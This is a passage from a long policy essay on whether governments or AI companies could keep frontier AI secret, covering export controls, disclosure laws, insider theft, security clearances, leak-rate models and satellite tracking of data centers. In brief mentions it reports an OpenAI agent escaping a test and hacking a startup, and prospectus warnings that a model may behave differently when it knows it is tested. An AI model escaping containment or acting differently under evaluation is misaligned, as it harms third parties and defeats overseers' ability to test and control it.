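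On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its newest and most powerful models. Fable is a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses, and officials had learned of a way around them. The letter barred every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off the models for everyone for 18 days. The company announced the order the same evening it was sent, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

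The order's legal basis was weakest in its broadest application, to customers who get only answers to their questions and never the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving customers answers is probably not a "release" of the technology. Commerce's rules treat cloud computing as a service, and under a rule it issued in 2016, potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

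Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model from its answers, but a close parallel in the regulations does not support that argument. Giving a foreign national in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the human-readable source code from it. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce later lifted the restrictions.

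Even a lawful order of this kind would have gaps. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that the order did not stop an American from questioning the model and passing the answers to someone abroad. The regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation, so Commerce could hardly recall an open-weight model. They can protect a model's weights, and perhaps unpublished methods, but they do not stop a company from announcing that the model exists or how well it performs.

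The Defense Production Act of 1950, the source of the "DX" rating, also lets the government lend money to suppliers and demand information from industry. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 order that made companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government could use the act to give a classified training run priority at a commercial data center, but not to classify the laboratory's other work, because the act covers production rather than secrecy.

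Congress would have to pass any broader secrecy law. Mark and Scher expect courts to insist on this under the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to show clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Much of the legislative effort in 2026 has gone into oversight instead. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation the same week. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked a startup.

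### The free-speech objection

Any law that classified privately made research would run into the First Amendment. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government has to show that the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The judge in the *Progressive* case found that an article about the hydrogen bomb met this standard. The government would have more trouble meeting it for a paper on a cheaper way to train a model, since somebody would still have to get the chips, train the model and misuse it before any harm occurred.

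Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They doubt that it protects model weights, because weights are instructions for a machine and don't express anything to a reader. Their argument about weights draws on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case over a professor's encryption code that left much of the question unsettled.

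If they are right, the government could restrict access to a model's weights more easily than to the ideas behind it. That would help a government trying to keep its lead, because stolen weights would end that lead soonest.

Consent avoids most of the constitutional problem. People cleared to see classified information sign agreements to keep it secret, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement of this kind against a former CIA officer. A laboratory that signed a classified contract would accept secrecy in exchange for money. But the government would have to persuade the laboratory and its researchers to agree, and their business gives them strong reasons to refuse.

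### Why companies tell

Stealth aircraft had one customer, which wanted secrecy, while Anthropic has hundreds of millions of users and took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company that kept its best models secret would lose some of the income that pays for the next ones.

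It could still sell a weaker version and keep the strongest for itself. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos from general sale. But it also announced the model publicly, which impressed customers and investors and alarmed officials. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

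A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus for investors. Anthropic filed a draft confidentially in June 2026, and Reuters had seen it by the end of September. Anthropic released the public version on October 26 with the total for its compute commitments blacked out, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. An amended filing gave the figure a week later.

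| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's spending commitments | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | At least $518 billion over a decade | Reuters, from the confidential draft |
| October 26 | Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate |
| October 26 | Blacked out | The public prospectus |
| November 2 | About $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | The amended prospectus |

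The three figures do not measure quite the same things, so the comparison is loose. Still, MarketWatch used what was known about Anthropic's deals with suppliers to come within about 10 percent of the number Anthropic had withheld.

The prospectus also shows who gets the money and how much. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, passes on a tally of $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft, and up to $86 billion for two smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips. Anthropic will also pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

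A rival can turn such a figure into a rough count of chips. An Nvidia H100, an older chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, might rent for $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 2.1 million of them. The assumed price may be off, and Anthropic is not necessarily renting H100s, but the estimate is good enough for a foreign intelligence service to see what sort of competitor it is facing.

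The filing seems to reveal much less about models that Anthropic has not released. Press accounts quote warnings, for example that a model may behave differently because it knows someone is testing it, or that unexpected abilities may appear only after release. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company will lose to rivals if that plan fails. Competitors can learn Anthropic's goal from this, but not how it intends to reach it.

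The prospectus presents national security mostly as a business risk. It mentions national security 22 times and existential risks to humanity three times, according to another column in Mint. It lists Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the June export restrictions, and warns that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

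A company with public shareholders can still do secret work. Lockheed and Northrop both had public shareholders while they built stealth aircraft, and federal securities rules keep classified information out of company filings. But a secret AI model would be harder to leave out than a secret aircraft, because compute is an AI company's largest expense. If a classified model used a big share of Anthropic's compute, investors would see the cost and ask why no product had come of it.

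### Laws that require disclosure

Some laws now require companies to tell governments about models that the public cannot use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

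The European Union's AI Act can require notice even earlier, before training ends. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

These duties require less disclosure than they seem to. California lets companies black out trade secrets and information that bears on national security, and it exempts the internal-risk summaries from its public records law. The EU act covers models that a company puts on the European market, and it excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Washington could probably also override the state laws for a classified program. But if a commercial laboratory is acting alone, some officials may learn about an internal model under the California rules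 while the company is keeping it from everyone else.

### The argument over nationalization

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious political proposal in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public should own half of the largest ones. The Trump administration had early discussions with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or a cut of the profits, according to reports cited in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

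The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). He argues that a few wealthy owners hold something like a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public should control it as a matter of sovereignty, without compensating the owners. He proposes using the Defense Production Act. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, answers that officials would end up deciding which companies deserve support and which technical approaches get developed. He thinks governments can address the dangers and the concentration of wealth through general regulations and broad taxes rather than ownership.

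Thierer's objection has some force for a field that advances through competing experiments, though the bomb and stealth aircraft show that governments can run technical projects well when the goal is clear. Ackerman's plan has a legal problem as well as a political one. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and in 1953 Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse. Even with a new law, the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

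Anthropic sold shares in November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion once all potential shares are counted. Buying half at that price would cost the government about $750 billion but would not give it control, because the founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. To gain control, the government would need the founders' agreement or an act of Congress.

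Supporters and opponents of government ownership argue mostly about power and money and say little about secrecy. A stake in the profits might work against secrecy, since the government would earn more whenever the company released a model. Full ownership would remove the need to please customers and investors, but taxpayers would have to replace the money from both. Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, and Congress could hardly approve such sums every year without anyone noticing.

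### What Washington has done so far

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the force answers to the president and his chief of staff, and coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, and civic and religious groups. Such broad public contact would be unusual for a body running a secret program, even one with an intelligence chief among its leaders.

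The government has been more secretive about how it reviews models than about the models themselves. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a voluntary framework that it finished in August and declined to publish. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies left out of the briefings might not take part because they did not know enough about the process. An opinion piece, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, suggests that the main benefit is a head start that the government could use to prepare cyber defenses or attacks. If so, the head start ends after 30 days, when the company releases the model.

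Staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, which tests models, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This gives the president's aides more influence over what the government learns about private companies' models, but it does not make the models or the methods behind them secret.

### Whether China could impose more secrecy

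China's government has broader powers over its companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret. Under the state secrets law, revised in 2024, scientific and technological information can be a state secret. A Chinese laboratory that objected could not count on independent courts. Beijing has also reportedly limited foreign travel by some AI researchers. State investors hold small stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, so the government can influence a company without buying it.

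Chinese regulators also know about many models before the public does. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to put many of their services through a security assessment and register the algorithms. The rules exempt systems that a company develops and uses only internally, which leaves the same gap as in the United States, though Chinese officials have other ways to find out about those systems.

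Yet Chinese companies have published more of their best work than their American rivals have. DeepSeek released its V4 family openly in 2026 and permanently cut the price of using the larger V4-Pro on its servers by three quarters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another open-weight model, came close to the leading American models on independent tests and beat them on some, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Publishing helps these companies commercially because it wins users abroad who might not trust a service in China and attracts developers who improve the software around the model. The Chinese government has also encouraged open-source AI.

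So Beijing has the power to order secrecy but has mostly let its companies release their models openly. A military laboratory could still train a model without releasing it, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed for ordinary business reasons. But an order to hide the best commercial work would be easy to notice, because people around the world wait for each new release. If DeepSeek and Moonshot suddenly stopped publishing, foreign analysts could conclude that their work had become secret, as Flerov concluded about fission research in 1942 when he noticed that papers on it were missing.

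## Whether the workforce could keep the secret

Employees have to carry out whatever secrecy a government or company orders. The nuclear program employed hundreds of thousands of people and told most of them very little. The leading AI companies are far smaller, but a larger share of their staff probably knows something a rival would want.

### How many people know

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figure from the company's registration filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Amid Anthropic rivalry, OpenAI to go against layoff boom*. Google and Meta build their models in divisions of much larger companies, so their total headcounts are a poor measure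 of how many people work on the models.

Anthropic's staff is about 4 percent of the size of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but more than twice as large as the staff of the Los Alamos laboratory, where most of the people who could have described the whole bomb worked.

Many of Anthropic's employees sell the product, write contracts or run offices rather than train models. AI companies do not publish how many people know how they trained their newest models, but the author lists of technical papers offer a rough guide. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credited about 280 people, and DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model listed about 200. Some worked on one small part and knew little about the rest. It therefore seems reasonable to guess that a few hundred people at a company know much of how its newest model was trained, and probably fewer could explain all of it. That number may fall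 further as AI systems do more of the research.

A few hundred out of 5,300 is around 5 percent. By comparison, under 2 percent of the nuclear workforce was at Los Alamos, and most residents there did not know the goal either. Even the uninformed majority at an AI company know what it makes and roughly when the next version is due, whereas a pipefitter at Hanford could spend a year there without learning what the plant made.

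### Changing jobs, talking and resigning

Knowledge most often leaves an AI company legally, when an employee takes a job with a competitor. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic hired co-founders of OpenAI and xAI, Microsoft's president of AI platform, and Meta's former head of data center construction (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*).

Employees can easily move between rival laboratories in California, where most of the leading American ones are based. A state law from 1872 voids nearly all non-compete clauses, contract terms that stop employees from joining a competitor after they leave. In Britain, where courts sometimes enforce these clauses, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

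A California company can still sue a former employee who takes documents or reveals a trade secret. It has much less power over what the person has learned about the work in general. Someone who helped train a frontier model knows which promising ideas failed in large experiments. A new employer can skip those experiments without seeing a stolen file, which shortens its catch-up time *c*. Critics of the Smyth Report had the same worry in 1945.

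When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the company they leave loses some of its advantage. The US government might mind less if a researcher moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, since the knowledge stays in the country. But each move increases the number of companies that have to protect the same secret, and a foreign intelligence service can target the least careful one.

Employees also talk to reporters. The *Financial Times* learned of OpenAI's hiring plan from two people with direct knowledge of it, and Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus about a month before the company published one. These leaks revealed scale and business plans. Some employees have also talked about unreleased models, but reporters have little use for the details of a training method.

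Public resignations have so far revealed little about methods. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks, while accepting that the companies could keep protecting their trade secrets.

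People who quit a secret program would find it harder to explain why, because doing so would reveal that the program existed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem at Los Alamos. He left in late 1944, when he concluded that Germany was not going to build a bomb, and did not publish his reasons until 1985. However, he had no easy way to reach the public during the war.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

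Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The original indictment said he pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. At trial they presented over 2,000 pages.

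The files described how Google builds the supercomputers it trains AI on. They covered Google's own AI chips, systems built around graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. This knowledge of methods is valuable, but the published accounts of the theft do not mention any model weights.

Ding was meanwhile looking for opportunities in China. A young technology company, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and he began joining its investor meetings around December 2022, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. One of its documents cited experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in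 China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent program until late 2023, months after the last upload.

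On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding, a former Google engineer, to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

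Ding's copying went on for almost a year at a company with some of the best computer security in the world, and he still had the files seven months later. The punishment was also light compared with the penalties for revealing state secrets. A British court gave Klaus Fuchs 14 years, the most the law allowed, and American law allows life in prison for passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States. Classifying AI methods would therefore make stealing them much riskier. That would probably deter someone like Ding, who wanted to start a business, more than it deterred Fuchs and Hall, who acted out of conviction.

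Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that people could use false identities to get jobs at the company and that outsiders could pressure its employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### What the Justice Department's task force is for

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, 2026. Attorney General Todd Blanche had set it up in an October 13 memorandum, which refers to the president's demand that American leadership in AI be "safeguarded against compromise" but is mostly about coordination. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will organize the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, sort out overlapping investigations, recommend priorities and deal with the White House's Super Intelligence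 Force. It will also write guidance for prosecutors, advise on legislation and take over the work of an AI task force the department created in January.

The FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division each have a representative on the department's AI task force. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle, though they can skip this in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Blanche said the task force would help keep critical technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

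In a future case like Ding's, espionage specialists could get involved earlier and look for evidence of a foreign government's role before the indictment. But the memorandum creates no new crime, so prosecutors would still have to prove what the thief knew and intended, and the rival may already have the files by then. The task force also has to deal with fraud and other misuse of AI, which could easily take up most of its time.

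### Who could get a clearance

If a government classified frontier AI, the people working on it would need a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Investigators check an applicant's criminal record and finances, and they may interview friends, acquaintances and relatives. Some applicants also take a polygraph test. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says a standard check takes months or even years. Six months would be as long as some of the head starts the secrecy is supposed to protect.

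Investigators consider debts and close relatives abroad because a foreign service could use them to tempt or pressure someone. The citizenship requirement excludes more people. Federal rules reserve clearances for US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, so even a permanent resident, as Ding was from 2021, normally cannot get one. A naturalized citizen from China can, but investigators would look closely at parents or siblings who still live there.

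These rules would exclude a large part of the field. AI Frontiers says that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, citing MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy. MacroPolo's latest talent tracker covers researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and treats them as roughly the top 20 percent of the field. It assigns each researcher to the country of their first degree. By this measure, 47 percent came from China. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent came from China and 37 percent from the United States, so more than 60 percent took their first degree abroad.

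The data is four years old and covers conference authors rather than employees of frontier laboratories. It also records where researchers took their first degrees, not their current citizenship, and many of those with foreign degrees have probably become Americans. Still, a rule that excluded even a third of the best people would slow a project down, and some of them would go to work for its rivals.

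The wartime government was more flexible about clearances. Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first nuclear reactor, was still an Italian citizen when it started up in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. In 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer over the objections of his own security officers. A president could also waive the usual rules for AI researchers. But Fuchs also got in through a shortcut, because the Americans relied on British assurances about the scientists Britain sent.

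A security clearance does not guarantee secrecy either. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, leaked a huge collection of National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013. Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could pose real threats. The agency started to require two people to approve decisions about sensitive data and monitored employees for unusual behavior.

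Many AI researchers could refuse to work in secret at a remote site because they have other offers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Pay would also make them harder to recruit. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or nearly $600,000 per employee for those six months, even using the larger September headcount. The federal government's general pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year. A contractor could pay more, but Congress would have to approve the money.

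### Travel limits in China

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the American government might detain an executive and use them as a bargaining chip. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterward that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the travel limits affect.

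Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese researchers or learn from them in conversation. They do little to protect methods that the researchers publish, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods. American employers cannot hold their workers' passports, but people with clearances generally have to report foreign trips in advance.

### How the chance of exposure grows

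In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the same calculation can be tried on a secret laboratory. He assumed that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know, the chance *L* that the secret is out after *t* years is

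L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate, 4.09 × 10^−6, comes from PRISM, an NSA surveillance program that Snowden revealed after about six years. The highest, 2.45 × 10^−4, is 60 times as large and comes from misleading forensic work at the FBI, which also came out after about six years. The estimate from the third secret, a US government study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, is close to the PRISM figure.

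Suppose that 5,000 people know a secret, roughly the size of Anthropic, and take the lowest leak rate. The chance that none of them leaks in a given year is (1 − 0.00000409)^5000, or about 0.980. The expression in the outer brackets is therefore about 0.020. Multiplying it by five years gives 0.101, and 1 − e^(−0.101) is 9.6 percent. The other cases work the same way:

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest leak rate | Chance of exposure in five years, highest leak rate |
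|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

With 200 people, about as many as are listed as authors on a DeepSeek paper, the secret would probably last five years even at the higher leak rate. With 100,000 it would probably not last that long at either rate, which fits Groves's decision to tell most of his workforce nothing. For a company of 5,000, whether it would last five years depends almost entirely on the leak rate. If the secret has to last only six months, the chance of a leak at a company that size narrows to between 1 and 30 percent.

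A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the paper's formula does not work if the number of people changes over time, because the calculated chance that a secret has already come out can then fall. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this without changing the results for a constant number of people, including those in the table.

The estimate of *p* is a more serious problem, since three cases can hardly support a general leak rate when one is so far from the other two. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that Grimes used only secrets that came out, because nobody can count those that did not, and this probably makes the leak rate too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions rather than the people who knew, which makes the rate too low. For PRISM, Grimes used all 30,000 NSA employees, which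 he acknowledged was probably far too many. If only 1,000 had known, the same case would give a leak rate 30 times as high, and the five-year risk for a group of 200 would rise from 0.4 to about 11 percent.

The assumption that one leak ends the secret also fits the Manhattan Project poorly. The Army counted more than 1,500 leaks, and Germany and Japan still did not find out what the project was doing. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the bomb's design without exposing anything to the public. That would not be a failure under Grimes's formula, but for a government trying to stay ahead of a rival, secret theft may be worse than public exposure. The table is better evidence for keeping the informed group small than for any particular probability.

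### Isolating only a few

Sella Nevo, who led a study at the research institute RAND on protecting model weights, thinks much less isolation is needed than people assume. His team defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateur hackers, to SL5, which should stop the most capable intelligence services. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole laboratory to work in a SCIF. Most employees do not need direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the harshest rules would apply only to the small groups who work directly with them. He acknowledged that the people affected would mostly dislike the rules.

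This seems right for weights. A researcher can send requests to a model and study its answers without being able to copy the weights, and an engineer who designs training data may never need to open the file that contains them. A company could clear a few dozen people, require two of them to approve each use of the weights, and change little about everyone else's work. It could also choose those few dozen from people who can get clearances, which would make the shortage of eligible researchers much less serious.

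Methods are harder to protect this way, because people need to know them to do their jobs. Whoever designs the training data knows what is in it, and the team that runs the experiments knows which ones worked. A laboratory could divide this knowledge, as Groves did, but its researchers would probably object, as Oppenheimer did. If it did not, several hundred people would have to keep the secret rather than a few dozen. A clearance obliges them to keep secrets for life but not to stay at the laboratory, and in California they could start work for a competitor the day after leaving.

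## Whether the data centers could be hidden

Even with a loyal staff, a developer needs many thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and the chips need a building, power and cooling. Groves built his plants before any satellite could photograph them. Today anyone can buy satellite photographs for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and older or coarser ones are often free.

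### How outsiders measure a data center

Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites holding an estimated 44 percent (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

To find a site, the analysts first look through news reports, rumors, older databases, company announcements and permits. A builder usually needs a permit to use the land, and sometimes another to burn gas for power, and local governments publish many of these permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch combined land-use maps, gas turbine permits and overhead photographs for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

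Once analysts have a location, they look for the power connection. A substation usually appears as a gray concrete lot with transformers and thin metal frames, though in hot countries it may be indoors. The power lines leading to it are often visible too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points to aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power and whose transmission lines show up in public satellite images. It also expresses doubt that any large data center currently gets its power through buried lines.

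A data center is easiest to follow during construction, because little changes on the outside afterward. Crews clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, close the roof and walls, and install the electrical and cooling equipment. Photographs of the open foundations may show where the rows of computers will stand.

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue to a site's power. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and a large AI site needs so much cooling that the equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Analysts count the units, measure the fans and the floor space, and use a model to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. The true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run.

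The last step converts power into chips. If *P* is the power of the whole facility, *k* the ratio between that and the power of the computing equipment alone, and *w* the power that one H100-equivalent uses, the number of H100-equivalents is

N = P / (k × w)

Epoch AI puts *k*, the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, at about 1.3. An H100 and its share of the server use roughly 1.3 kilowatts. So if an analyst estimates from the cooling equipment that a facility uses 260 MW, the computing equipment uses 200 MW and the site holds about 154,000 H100s. If the cooling estimate is off by a factor of two, the true number could be anywhere from 77,000 to 308,000. Permits and company statements can narrow that range.

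### Huawei's site at Horinger

Outsiders have fewer documents to go on in China, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, still estimates that the data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment, and that it cost $6.4 billion.

Crews began clearing three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Two of the zones later got as much cooling as AI chips require. The third did not, so it probably does ordinary computing.

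The analysts then had to decide when each building started to work. In June 2025 they counted Building 1 as operating, partly because some of its cooling fans had colored fringes in the photograph. Satellite cameras often record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a colored fringe. In March 2026, water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that Building 1 was still running. Building 4 had towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch waited until May to count it, when the fans were turning and there were cars out front. Building 5 followed in August and nearly doubled the estimate for the site, from 41,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000.

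The forecasts for the site rely more on assumptions. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed a construction filing around September 23. Epoch allowed three more months for installing servers, so it expects the building to operate from late December. Building 6 should bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW in early 2028. Epoch estimated Building 6's capacity from a report that it can hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer chips, and reduced that number by about a quarter because only 76 percent of the rack space in the area is reportedly in use.

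Estimating Horinger's compute from its power use alone would have given the wrong answer. The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has more compute than any other site in Epoch AI's database. It runs about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 0.85 kilowatts each. An analyst who thought Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would have estimated its compute at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the correct number. Photographs do not show which chips are inside, so Epoch relied on company disclosures and on which chips Huawei could get.

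Even the figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents may overstate the compute Horinger can use for training. H100-equivalents are based on chips' peak speeds, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, and developers rarely reach those speeds in training. Measured in H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2.

But nobody tried to hide Horinger. The ceremony and the filing were public, and the analysts knew where to point the camera.

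### Where photographs contradicted companies

The Federation of American Scientists compared photographs with official statements about two sites. The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned a 100 MW data center. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free European satellite image from the day before shows disturbed soil and the outline of the site, so the announcement was accurate.

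In April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and crews still seem to have been laying concrete slabs in late May and June. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the analyst acknowledges. Khazna had also promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but it later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the photographs much better.

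The second site is Colossus, the older of xAI's two Memphis sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane for an environmental group showed 35 there by April 2025. Satellite images could also have shown the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It got approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and an image from October shows 12.

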